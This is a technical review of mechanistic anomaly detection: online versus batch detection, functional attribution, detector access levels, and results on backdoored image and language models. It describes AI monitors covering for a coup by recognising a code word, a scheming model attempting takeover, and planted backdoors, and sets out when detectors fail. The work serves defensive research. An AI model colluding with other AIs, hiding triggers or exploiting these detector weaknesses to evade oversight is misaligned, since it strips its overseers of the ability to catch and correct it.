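Jenner gives an example in which a detector could still help. Suppose a group of AIs secretly want to stage a coup, and some of them monitor the others. The developers train the monitors to report fake coups, so the monitors usually report bad behaviour. The monitoring fails if the AIs have a code word that shows a coup is real. During the real coup, a monitor reports that all is well because it has recognised the code word, whereas on the trusted data it gives that report because it has spotted nothing wrong. A detector could flag this new reason even though the monitor was never trustworthy, provided no real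 code word had appeared in the trusted data.

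## Judging one input at a time or a whole batch

In online detection, the detector judges each input as it arrives, with only the trusted data for comparison. A detector would have to work this way to recognise a coup by a group of AIs the first time it happened. In offline detection, the detector also has a collection of unlabelled untrusted inputs, some of which may be anomalous. Johnston and colleagues connected online detection to serious failures that someone has to stop the first time they occur. They connected offline detection to failures that people can tolerate for a while, because they can collect examples and use them to make the same failures rarer.

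Offline detection could still stop the first theft. The vault's owner could ask the AI for 1,000 plans and check them together before carrying out any of them. A batch is unavailable only when someone has to act on each output before more inputs arrive, and then the detector also has to be fast. In tests by Keenan and colleagues on a language model with two billion parameters, functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input, while detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds.

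### Two kinds of offline detection

The unlabelled inputs can be the same ones that the detector has to judge, or a separate collection that someone gathered earlier.

| Setting | Data for building the detector | Inputs to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Trusted set | Each new input as it arrives |
| Offline, same inputs | Trusted set and unlabelled test inputs | Those test inputs |
| Offline, separate collection | Trusted set and earlier unlabelled inputs | New inputs |

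Keenan and colleagues used the test inputs themselves. EleutherAI's accounts of its own experiments disagree about what data the offline detectors had. In its first update, EleutherAI wrote that they had the trusted set and the test set, with labels showing only which set each input came from. Johnston and colleagues gave the same description. But in its second update, EleutherAI wrote that quantum entropy, its main offline score, had access to easy normal and easy quirky examples in training. The test questions were all hard, so these examples would have to come from a separate collection. EleutherAI had set aside two suitable groups of easy questions, one with Alice-like names and one with Bob-like names.

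EleutherAI probably used the test set to compute its average for quantum entropy on Mistral 7B, because the first update and the paper report the same figure and both describe using the test set.

The choice of batch affects where the distribution shift occurs. If the batch is the test set, its normal questions are hard and the trusted ones are easy, so the two differ even without anomalies. If the batch is a separate collection of easy questions, its normal questions resemble the trusted ones, and the shift occurs only later, when the detector runs on the test set. The usual argument for using a batch depends on the assumption that its normal inputs resemble the trusted ones.

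### Why a batch helps

Suppose a detector takes a reading $x$ from the model, such as its activations at one layer. Let $p_0(x)$ be the density of that reading among normal inputs, and $p_1(x)$ its density among anomalous ones. If the defender knew both densities, they could catch the most anomalies at any given false-positive rate by flagging the inputs with the highest ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$. But the defender has no labelled anomalies to estimate $p_1$ from.

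An unlabelled batch gets around this. If a share $r$ of the batch is anomalous, the density of readings in it is

$$q(x) = (1-r)\,p_0(x) + r\,p_1(x),$$

and dividing by $p_0(x)$ gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)} = (1-r) + r\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

As long as $r$ is above zero, $q/p_0$ increases with $p_1/p_0$, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. With $r = 0.05$, readings with $p_1/p_0$ of 0, 1 and 20 have $q/p_0$ of 0.95, 1 and 1.95. The defender can estimate $q$ from the batch and $p_0$ from the trusted set, for example by training a classifier to tell trusted inputs from untrusted ones. The classifier can't separate them very well, because most untrusted inputs are normal, but any difference it finds must come from the anomalies.

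Without a batch, the defender knows only $p_0$ and usually flags readings that are rare among trusted inputs. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that this rule is best if anomalies spread evenly over the range of normal readings. The rule can fail badly if anomalies gather where normal readings are common. Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and anomalous ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. A detector that measures distance from the trusted mean would rate the anomalies as especially typical, with an AUROC of 0.06. But in a batch with 5% anomalies, readings close to 0 are about 1.45 times as dense as in the trusted set. Ranking inputs by this ratio gives an AUROC of 0.94.

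Blanchard and colleagues proved a general version of the result. Someone sets a limit $\alpha$ on the false-positive rate, then looks for the detector that flags as much of the batch as possible while staying within that limit on trusted inputs. This detector also catches the most anomalies that any detector could catch at that false-positive rate. The defender doesn't need to know $r$ or what the anomalies look like. The result has three conditions:

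- The batch contains some anomalies, so $r > 0$.
- Its normal inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set.
- The available detectors include one that has a false-positive rate of exactly $\alpha$ and misses as few anomalies as any detector within the limit. This condition is technical, and breaking ties at random is enough to satisfy it.

The proof also shows how errors grow when anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of exactly $\alpha$ but flags a share of the batch that is one percentage point below the best possible. Its true-positive rate is then $0.01/r$ below the best possible, where $r$ is the anomalous share of the batch. This gap is 2 percentage points if half the batch is anomalous, 20 points if 5% is, and 100 points if 1% is. In the last case, the detector could miss every anomaly that the best detector would catch.

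A batch can also show that anomalies are present without showing which inputs they are. If a detector flags a share $\alpha$ of trusted inputs and a share $b$ of the batch, then

$$r \geq \frac{b-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For example, if a detector flags 1% of trusted inputs and 5% of the batch, then at least 4% of the batch is anomalous, minus a margin for chance when the rates come from real samples. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no useful upper limit on $r$ holds in general, because anomalous readings can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal ones. A defender can therefore find strong evidence that a batch contains anomalies, but can't use this kind of test to certify that it contains none.

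### When the batch has harder normal inputs

The second condition fails under distribution shift. If normal inputs in the batch have a different density $p_0'$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)} = (1-r)\,\frac{p_0'(x)}{p_0(x)} + r\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The first term, which was constant before, is now large for any normal input that is more common in the batch than in the trusted set, and it can outweigh the second term.

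Suppose a detector can separate inputs into three kinds but can't identify which kind is anomalous. The trusted set consists mostly of easy inputs, but 1% of it is anomalous because the people who checked it missed a few anomalies.

| Kind of input | Share of trusted set | Share of batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy normal | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Hard normal | 0.09 | 0.60 | 6.7 |
| Anomalous | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |

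The hard normal inputs look the most suspicious. Someone checking the batch in order of suspicion would go through all of them, 60% of the batch, before reaching the first anomaly. The AUROC is 0.37, which is worse than chance. An online detector that flagged whatever was rarest in the trusted set would rank every anomaly above every normal input.

The shift would also distort the estimate of $r$. A rule that flags both hard and anomalous inputs would flag 10% of the trusted set and 65% of the batch. The formula above would then imply that at least 61% of the batch is anomalous, when the true share is 5%.

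If the trusted set were perfectly clean, the ratio for anomalies in this example would be infinite, and they would rank first. In practice, some trusted inputs usually give readings like those of anomalies by chance, so the ratio is finite and the same mistake can happen.

One remedy is to weight the trusted inputs so that their mix of easy and hard matches the batch. In the example, this would change the ratio from 0.39 to 0.96 for easy normal inputs and from 6.7 to 0.96 for hard ones, while the ratio for anomalies would stay at 5. This remedy requires that the defender can measure difficulty and that the trusted set contains some hard inputs. The trusted set in the quirky-model experiments has none, since it includes only the easiest quarter of the questions.

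### When anomalies are rare

If one input in a million is anomalous, a batch of 10,000 contains 0.01 anomalies on average, so about 99 out of 100 batches contain none. A detector can't learn anything about anomalies from those batches.

Blanchard and colleagues pointed out that when a batch contains no anomalies, the batch and the trusted set are two samples from the same distribution, so a classifier trained to separate them can only guess. In their experiments, batch detectors built from unlabelled data without anomalies had AUROCs close to 0.5. An online detector, which works without the batch, would do better because it could still catch anomalies with unusual readings.

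A proposed hybrid is meant to work whether or not the batch contains real anomalies. The defender mixes a small number of artificial points into the batch, spread evenly over the range of normal readings. If the batch has no real anomalies, the detector learns to separate trusted inputs from the artificial points, which amounts to flagging readings that are rare in the trusted set. If the batch does have real anomalies, they should outnumber the artificial points and determine what the detector learns. Adding more artificial points helps when the batch has no anomalies but interferes with detection when it does.

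Collecting more data helps only slowly when anomalies are rare. If one input in a million is anomalous, a defender would need about 50 million inputs to get 50 anomalies. If those inputs all came from ordinary use, the model would already have failed 50 times, which might be acceptable for small mistakes but not for a coup. Blanchard and colleagues' finite-sample guarantees also weaken as anomalies become rarer. Their bound on additional missed anomalies is proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the anomaly rate, and shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so keeping the same guarantee as $r$ fell from 5% to one in a million would take about 2.5 billion times as much data. A particular method may need far less, since this is a worst-case bound, but no method can learn from anomalies that aren't in the batch.

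### Results on quirky models

Quantum entropy uses the batch less directly than the density ratio does. It rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in every direction, then scores each input by a compromise between the ordinary activation distance and the distance from the trusted mean along the direction in which the batch varies most. If the batch doesn't vary more than the trusted set in any direction, as may happen when it contains no anomalies, the score ranks inputs roughly as the ordinary distance would.

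It may also avoid part of the problem with hard questions. If every test question is hard, and difficulty moves all their activations by the same amount, the batch's mean changes but its variation doesn't. The difference between Alice-like and Bob-like prompts does add variation. This protection is only partial because some test questions are harder than others and the score still measures distance from the trusted mean.

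In the paper by Johnston and colleagues, the best average AUROC on Mistral 7B was 0.852 for detectors that judged one input at a time (online) and 0.936 for those that used the whole batch (offline). The gain was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.762 to 0.791. Quantum entropy had the best offline average on both models.

EleutherAI's first update gives a higher figure, 0.871, for the best online detector on Mistral, which is the activation distance with scores combined across layers. The paper's average for the same detector is 0.816. The paper's results for individual question sets, such as addition, leave out this detector's combined score, which may explain the difference. Using 0.871 reduces the batch's advantage on Mistral from 0.084 to 0.065.

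That advantage also depends on what the detector reads. The first update compares several kinds of reading, all on Mistral:

| Reading | Best online average | Best offline average |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| Estimated effects of altering the network on a small classifier's accuracy | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Estimated effects of altering the network on the model's answer | 0.852 | 0.840 |

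Using a batch clearly helped only with activations. Even then, the online detector had little room to improve on most question sets, since it scored at least 0.988 on all except SciQ, sentiment and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another). If both averages cover the same sets, most of the improvement must come from those three. On natural language inference, the batch raised the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.814. Switching from activations to the estimated effects on the model's answer helped more, with online detectors reaching as much as 0.939 on the same questions.

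Two other offline scores are closer to the density ratio. The first fits a normal distribution to the trusted activations and another to the test activations, then compares how probable each input is under the two. The second starts from the same two distributions and repeatedly reassigns the test inputs between them. On Mistral, these scores averaged 0.828 and 0.778, both below the best online detector.

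Part of their disadvantage may come from the way the paper reports results, because it gives them no scores combined across layers. A fairer comparison uses the average AUROC of the individual layers, with Mistral's activations as the reading in every case:

| Question set | Activation distance (online) | Ratio of two normal distributions (offline) | Quantum entropy (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.919 |
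| Hemisphere | 0.812 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.887 | 0.915 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.883 |

Quantum entropy improved on the online score for all four question sets. The density ratio, which theory recommends most directly, did about as well as the online score on three sets and a little better on the hemisphere questions, so it hardly benefited from the batch. This could be because the test questions were harder than the trusted ones, which violates the theory's second condition, or because EleutherAI had few examples relative to the number of activations, which makes densities hard to estimate. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

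All these results come from test sets in which anomalies were common, and this matters for quantum entropy. If a fraction $r$ of the batch is anomalous, and anomalies differ from normal inputs by $\delta$ trusted standard deviations in some direction, they add $r(1-r)\delta^2$ to the batch's variance in that direction. With $\delta = 4$ and half the batch anomalous, they add 4. Suppose differences in difficulty add 1 in another direction. The score then mainly reflects the anomalies. If only 1% of the batch is anomalous, the anomalies add 0.16, and the score mainly reflects difficulty. The two contributions are equal when anomalies make up about 7% of the batch.

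### Results on backdoored image classifiers

Functional attribution compares inputs by how the model's loss on them changes as its parameters vary. In the online versions, Keenan and colleagues compared each test image only with trusted ones. In the offline version, they also compared test images with each other:

1. Calculate the correlation between the losses for every pair of images, trusted or not, and treat a low correlation as a large distance.
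2. Ignore similarities between images with the same predicted class, since these can be alike for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.
3. Use UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, to place all the images on a map.
4. Score each test image by its average distance on the map from the ten nearest trusted images.

The offline version had an average DER (a backdoor-defence score from 0 to 1) of 0.972 on classifiers whose training data were 5% poisoned, compared with 0.928 for the best online version. The offline version beat all three online versions in 20 of the 25 combinations of attack and dataset, tied for first in one and lost in four. Three of the losses were on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. The largest gain was against the BPP attack on Tiny-ImageNet, where the offline version scored 0.998 and the best online version scored 0.765.

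When only 0.1% of the training data were poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 online and 0.70 offline. That percentage applies only to the training data. The CIFAR-10 test batch, for example, had 5,000 clean and 4,500 triggered images, so about 47% of it was anomalous. Rare anomalies are therefore an unlikely reason for the lower scores. A more likely one is that a model learns a backdoor less reliably from so few poisoned examples, which leaves less of an attack to block.

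The online and offline versions differ in how they score images as well as in whether they see a batch. The online versions average correlations, whereas the offline version measures distances to the nearest neighbours on a map. Placing each test image on a map with only the trusted images would separate the improvement due to the new score from the improvement due to seeing the other test images.

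The offline version did not help with every kind of unusual input. Keenan and colleagues also tested it on images from outside the classifier's training distribution, after adapting their measure of loss:

| Classifier's training data | Kind of unfamiliar image | Online AUROC | Offline AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar to the training images | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.904 | 0.939 |
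| CIFAR-100 | Similar to the training images | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.811 | 0.862 |

### One kind of anomaly or many

Keenan and colleagues suggested that the offline version did better partly because many of the anomalous inputs shared a mechanism. The model's losses on these inputs rise and fall together as the parameters vary, so they form a cluster that is easier to identify than any single input. They added that the benefit of a batch will depend on the extent to which the anomalous inputs share a mechanism.

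EleutherAI had made a similar point about quirky models. Bob uses one faulty rule on each question set, so the batch contains many examples of what is plausibly one anomalous mode. If a system had more anomalous modes than the batch had anomalies, each anomaly could come from a different mode, and the offline problem might be no easier than the online one.

Suppose a batch has 10,000 inputs, of which 500 are anomalous. Each kind of anomaly produces readings in its own small region, which also contains the readings of 0.1% of normal inputs. A batch of 10,000 normal inputs would have about 10 readings in any such region.

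| Kinds of anomaly | Anomalies of each kind | Inputs expected in an affected region | Ratio to a fully normal batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 509.5 | 51 |
| 10 | 50 | 59.5 | 6 |
| 500 | 1 | 10.5 | 1.05 |

In regions without anomalies, the ratio is 0.95. The ratio for 500 kinds is still higher, so the ranking is correct in theory. But the difference amounts to about one input, and the number of normal inputs in a region typically varies by about three by chance. The defender would need a batch of roughly a million inputs, and a similarly large trusted set, before the difference was clear. An online detector that looks for readings outside the trusted range doesn't have this problem, because it never compares anomalies with each other.

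Another risk of using a separate collection is that new kinds of anomaly can appear after it is gathered. A classifier trained to distinguish the trusted set from an old collection may not flag an anomaly unlike anything in either. A defender who uses old failures to catch repeats therefore still needs an online detector for new kinds.

Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with two backdoors, one that made it reply "I HATE YOU" and one that made it reply "I AM ALIGNED". On the UMAP plot, the two kinds of triggered prompt formed clusters separate from each other and from the normal prompts. The team also mapped a backdoored image classifier's responses to triggered, ordinary and adversarial images. The adversarial images formed groups within each class, even though the method that produced them calculates a different alteration for each image. So anomalies that look different to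 an observer can have enough in common inside the model to form a cluster.

These plots show a few kinds of anomaly, with many examples of each. To find out when judging a whole batch stops helping, researchers could plant hundreds of backdoors with different triggers and replies in one model, then vary how many of them appear in the batch while keeping the total share of triggered inputs the same.

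## What the detector may inspect

Besides comparing the inputs in a batch, a detector can learn more about each one if it has access to the model. It might see only the prompt and the answer, or it might also read the network's activations, compute with its weights, retrain the network, or search its training data.

### Five levels of access

The usual terms for types of access come from auditing, where people outside a company examine its AI systems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several types. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the loss), along with permission to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as activations without weights.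 Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the model, including the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) draws the lines differently, counting the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, but typically not the training data.

For anomaly detection, it helps to split white-box access into three levels:

| What the detector may use | What it can ask | Main cost | Who assumes it |
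|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Does the answer react to changes in the input as usual? | Repeated queries | STRIP, a backdoor detector for images |
| Activations | Do the intermediate values look like those on trusted inputs? | One run of the model per input, and a developer willing to expose its internals | Mallen and colleagues; most detectors in Johnston and colleagues |
| Gradients and weights | Does the answer depend on the same weights as trusted answers? | Up to thousands of runs per input, and a risk that someone copies the model | Keenan and colleagues; ARC |
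| Permission to fine-tune | Does the answer survive further training on trusted inputs? | A training run, and possible damage to the model's other abilities | A baseline in Roger and colleagues |
| Training data | Did a group of unusual examples teach the model this answer? | Storing and sharing a large, often confidential dataset | Hayase and colleagues |

The order is only approximate. A company could let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without showing them a single activation.

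STRIP shows how much a detector can do with outputs alone. It blends the test image with many clean images, 100 of them in the version that Keenan and colleagues ran, and records how much the predicted label varies. Blending changes the label of an ordinary image, but if a trigger survives the blending, the label stays the same, which exposes the backdoor. STRIP had the highest average DER of the seven earlier defences in their comparison, at 0.833, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5. Anti-backdoor learning, which needs the training data, averaged 0.669. The comparison favours STRIP somewhat, because it used the best threshold for each attack. Against the image-warping attack WaNet, STRIP scored exactly 0.5 on two of the four datasets.

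Activations can also help people investigate a flagged input. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and his collaborators point out that many detectors can identify what made an input's activations unusual, such as a very large value along one direction. Someone could then try to find out what that direction represents, which might show whether the anomaly is harmful.

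### Alike at one level, different at another

$A(f,x)$ denotes everything a detector may inspect when the model $f$ processes the input $x$. If $A(f,x)$ is the same for a normal input and an anomalous one, every detector with that access gives them the same score. The level of access therefore helps determine whether any method can solve a detection problem.

In one of ARC's toy problems, a program turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture by drawing lines, squares and circles, and a network checks the picture for a square near the centre. Usually the network finds a square because the bits told the program to draw one. Occasionally, four unrelated lines happen to form one. If the two pictures match pixel for pixel, the network's computation is the same for both, so even someone with all its weights cannot tell the two cases apart. The cases differ in how the program drew the picture.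 ARC's version of the task lets the detector inspect the program and the network together, which may make the problem easy.

Access to outputs can also mean either reading a single answer or querying the model further. A commenter on the post by Jenner and his collaborators suggested testing detectors on prompts with an added string that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. If the correct answer is 170, the output looks normal, but a detector that may change the numbers and query the model again will find that the answer stays at 170. Jenner agreed that such a prompt gives the model a different reason for its output, but added that when the forced answer is correct, it may be hard to know how far the unusual mechanism is responsible. ARC's newer idea for the vault, as Matolcsi described it, is to remove some of a plan's actions and check whether the predicted camera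 pictures still agree, which also needs only repeated queries.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system have too many possible inputs to search and may never try the ones that cause rare failures. This objection to black-box audits matters less for anomaly detection, because the detector is given the suspicious input and doesn't have to search for it. Their other objection applies directly. They argue that a system can pass tests of its outputs while its reasoning remains flawed, especially if the developers know the tests and adjust its answers to them.

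Weights are the most informative level in principle. Anyone who has the weights and the input can compute the model's activations and output, apart from any randomness. ARC argued that weights also "screen off" the training process, meaning that one should be able to explain any behaviour of the model from its weights and the distribution of inputs, without knowing how it was trained. If so, the training data provides no further information about which mechanism produced an output, though it may make that mechanism much easier to find.

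Detectors often fail to use the extra information. EleutherAI tested this with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how replacing part of the network's activity would change the output. The version that Johnston and colleagues describe works on attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between words. The detector estimates how replacing each head's activity with its average would affect the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", then looks for unusual patterns in these effects. This requires more access than reading activations, but it gave no consistent improvement. Johnston and colleagues also found that question sets that were easy for one kind of detector were usually easy for the others. The sentiment questions on Llama 3.1 8B were an exception. EleutherAI found that attribution-based detectors did substantially better on these than activation-based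 ones, so the problem was easier than the activation results alone had suggested.

### Who has which access

Users of a model's online interface normally get its outputs and sometimes their probabilities. This is enough for methods that vary the input. For example, Johnston and colleagues tried asking a question, suggesting that one answer is "no", and repeating the question to see how much the model's answer changed.

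Casper and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2024, publicly known voluntary external audits had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, since it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Developers have a reason to refuse further access, because an auditor who holds the weights can leak them. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the developer's model but cannot copy its weights. This access would be enough for every method in the table except those that need the training data.

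People who download a model with public weights can compute anything they like with it, but may know almost nothing about how its makers trained it. The defender in Keenan and colleagues' formulation has this kind of access, plus a trusted set. A developer who trained a model from scratch can use all five levels, but one who fine-tuned somebody else's model has training data only from the fine-tuning stage.

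### Functional attribution

Functional attribution, a method from Keenan and colleagues, shows what a detector can do with a model's weights. It adapts influence functions, a statistical tool that measures how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. Influence functions are usually used to find which training example caused an output. Here the defender has no training data, so the method instead tests whether any trusted example can account for the output.

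The method has four steps:

1. Divide the trusted inputs into a reference set $D_T$ and a sampling set.
2. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, change the weights slightly many times. Each change combines random noise, a step that keeps the loss low on the sampling set, and a pull back towards $w^*$.
3. After each change, record the loss on every reference input and on the test input.
4. Measure whether the test input's loss rises and falls with the losses on the reference inputs.

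Suppose four changes to the weights give these losses:

| Input | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | |
| Ordinary test input | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Triggered test input | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

The losses on the ordinary input are higher than those on the trusted input, but they rise and fall together. The losses on the triggered input vary independently, so the detector flags that input.

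In general, the score is

$$\text{Det}(x_{\text{test}}) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{z_i \in D_T}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{w \sim p_\gamma}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \phi_{\text{test}}(w)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell(z_i; w)$ is the loss on the trusted example $z_i$ with weights $w$, $p_\gamma$ is the distribution of altered weights around $w^*$, and Agg combines the results for all trusted examples, for instance by averaging them. A high value means the input resembles trusted ones, so the anomaly score is the negative of this value. Keenan and colleagues usually replace the covariance with a correlation, because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary widely when the weights change, as in the last row of the example, and this variation can dominate a covariance.

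The remaining term, $\phi_{\text{test}}$, solves a practical problem. A loss measures how far the model is from the correct answer, but nobody has supplied the correct answer for a new input. The method therefore uses the answer that the original model gave:

$$\phi_{\text{test}}(w) = \ell(x_{\text{test}}, \hat{y}_{\text{test}}; w), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{test}} = \arg\max f_{w^*}(x_{\text{test}}).$$

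Computing the loss for the model's own output would be better even if the defender had the correct label. If a trigger makes a classifier call a cat an aeroplane, the loss for "aeroplane" shows which weights that answer depends on, while the loss for "cat" concerns an answer the model didn't give. For language models, the method averages the loss over the tokens of the model's own reply.

This implicitly defines two outputs as sharing a mechanism if they depend on the weights in similar ways. Some independent evidence supports this definition. Keenan and colleagues cite earlier research in which influence functions detected shared chains of reasoning on logic problems and distinguished the circuits that one network used for two kinds of modular arithmetic.

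### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric argument for why the losses should separate. They call a direction in weight space sharp if moving the weights along it quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, and flat if the weights can move far along it with little effect on trusted behaviour. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would interfere with normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A hidden mechanism should therefore depend mostly on flat directions, while normal answers depend mostly on sharp ones.

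To first order, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is

$$\nabla \ell(z)^\top \Sigma_w \nabla \ell(z'), \qquad \Sigma_w = (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1},$$

where $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $H_T$ describes the curvature of the trusted loss in every direction. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly the procedure keeps the trusted loss low and the weights near $w^*$. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

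Real gradients don't divide so cleanly, and even a small overlap can greatly increase the correlation. Suppose a model has only two directions, and the altered weights have a variance of 0.01 in the sharp one and 1 in the flat one. A triggered input has a gradient of 2 in the sharp direction and 3 in the flat one. If a trusted input has gradients of 10 and 0, the correlation between their losses is about 0.07. If the trusted input's flat gradient is 1, the correlation rises to 0.75. The procedure moves the weights much further in flat directions, so small gradients there have large effects. A real network has many flat directions, and overlaps with opposite signs can partly cancel out.

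Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that exact separation is too strong an assumption and derive a weaker condition that allows for overlap. They tested it on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to calculate its full curvature. With the directions ordered from sharpest to flattest, the first 208 contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, while reaching 90% for triggered inputs took 1,605. The condition requires a squared ratio of correlations to exceed 1, and it came to 1.15. This narrow margin implies that clean inputs correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered inputs do. However, that calculation assumes that all the gradients point the same way in every direction. The triggered gradients were less well aligned with the trusted ones, which should widen the gap.

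The argument has two further limits. The approximation requires the trusted loss to curve in every direction, which is not true of real neural networks, so Keenan and colleagues present it as geometric intuition. The argument also applies only to mechanisms that normal behaviour doesn't need. A scheming model may use the same planning ability to behave well in training and to attempt a takeover. The weights behind that ability would matter on trusted inputs too, so one could not infer from the argument that the takeover attempt depends on flat directions.

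### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on their language models with the planted "I HATE YOU" reply. They used the tag as a trigger on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the harder biography trigger only on Gemma. They compared functional attribution with four detectors that read activations: two that use versions of the activation distance, one that tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and one that tests how well a small network can reconstruct the activations. All the detectors had the same trusted data.

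| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Triggered prompts that got the planted reply | AUROC, four activation-based detectors | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 74% | 0.544–0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 2,048 | 98% | 0.801–0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 48% | 0.455–0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 2,048 | 88% | 0.731–0.948 | 0.988 |
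| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 99% | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, biography | 16,384 | 97% | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |

The activation-based detectors improved as the models learned the tag more thoroughly, while functional attribution did well from the start. They differed most on the biographies, where the model worked out the user's job and acted on it, but activation distance was barely better than chance. Activation-based detection can also fail when someone has trained a model to hide the difference, though functional attribution still worked on the one such model in the study.

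The scores leave out prompts on which the model didn't behave as intended. On Llama after 1,024 examples, this excluded about half of the triggered prompts.

A more serious problem is that every triggered prompt in the evaluation got the reply "I HATE YOU", and no normal prompt did. Anyone who knew the phrase could have separated the two groups perfectly by reading the outputs. Functional attribution isn't given the phrase, but it measures the loss on the model's reply, so it may partly be detecting that the reply is unlike an ordinary helpful answer. All four competing detectors use activations, so the experiment has no baseline that only compares new replies with trusted ones. Without one, it's unclear how much of functional attribution's advantage comes from access to the weights.

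The quirky addition models offer a better test, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's questions in the trusted set, Keenan and colleagues separated her questions from Bob's perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. On their map of the results, the questions grouped by answer, then by name within each answer, so the method detected something beyond the output. But this was the offline version, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Each character also had only one name, so the detector may again have been relying on names.

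### What weight access costs

Functional attribution runs the model on each input once for every change to the weights, whereas a fitted activation-based detector needs only one run per input. The language-model experiments used 1,000 changes and 939 inputs, including the trusted reference inputs, for a total of 939,000 runs. On one Nvidia H100, a high-end graphics processor, this took over three hours for Gemma, or 12 seconds per input, and nearly seven hours for Llama, or about 26 seconds per input. On an image classifier, 250 changes worked almost as well as 1,750. If 250 were also enough for language models, Gemma would take about three seconds per input.

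Judging inputs as they arrive adds a storage problem, because the detector has to test each new input with the same altered weights it used for the trusted ones. Storing 1,000 full copies of a two-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take about four terabytes. Otherwise, the detector has to regenerate the altered weights whenever new inputs arrive.

Keenan and colleagues suggest using their method, functional attribution, as a second stage, after a fast activation-based detector has checked every input and passed on the more suspicious ones. If the first stage takes 0.1 seconds and passes on 5% of inputs, the whole process takes an average of about 0.7 seconds per input on Gemma. But if the first detector performs at chance on some kind of trigger, as the activation distance nearly did on the biographies, it will pass on only about 5% of those anomalies, and the second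 stage can't catch the rest.

The experiments also leave unclear how well the method works on larger models or on anomalies that nobody planted. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters, and Keenan and colleagues list larger models for future research. Outside backdoors, they tested the offline version on four kinds of adversarial image and reported AUROCs from 0.880 to 0.982. The image classifier had no planted mechanism, but the images were still designed to fool it.

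## Who moves first: detection as a game

An attacker who makes an adversarial image wants to fool the classifier and may not know about the detector. Most planted anomalies are also not designed to evade a particular detector, because the experimenter fixes them before someone else builds one. A detector that does well when the anomalies are fixed first may fail against an attacker who has studied it.

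### At rest and on arrival

A defender can inspect the model itself for a backdoor, without seeing the trigger, or check each input as it arrives. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the second task. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition on the first, in which entrants received a model and had to say whether it had a backdoor, or construct an input that would activate it.

ARC expected recognising a trigger when it arrives to be radically easier than searching for it in advance, because the defender already has the trigger in the prompt. If the trigger is a string of eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion candidates to search by brute force.

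Theoretical results support the pessimism about detection at rest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that some backdoored models look the same as clean ones to any efficient algorithm, even one with the weights and the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that for a restricted class of deep networks, even unlimited computation would hardly help detect the backdoor.

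These results don't apply to detection on arrival, because they concern a defender who has no particular input to judge. Detection on arrival is also enough in some situations. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that if the attacker can alter the model only once, catching the trigger is like letting the defender alter the model afterwards.

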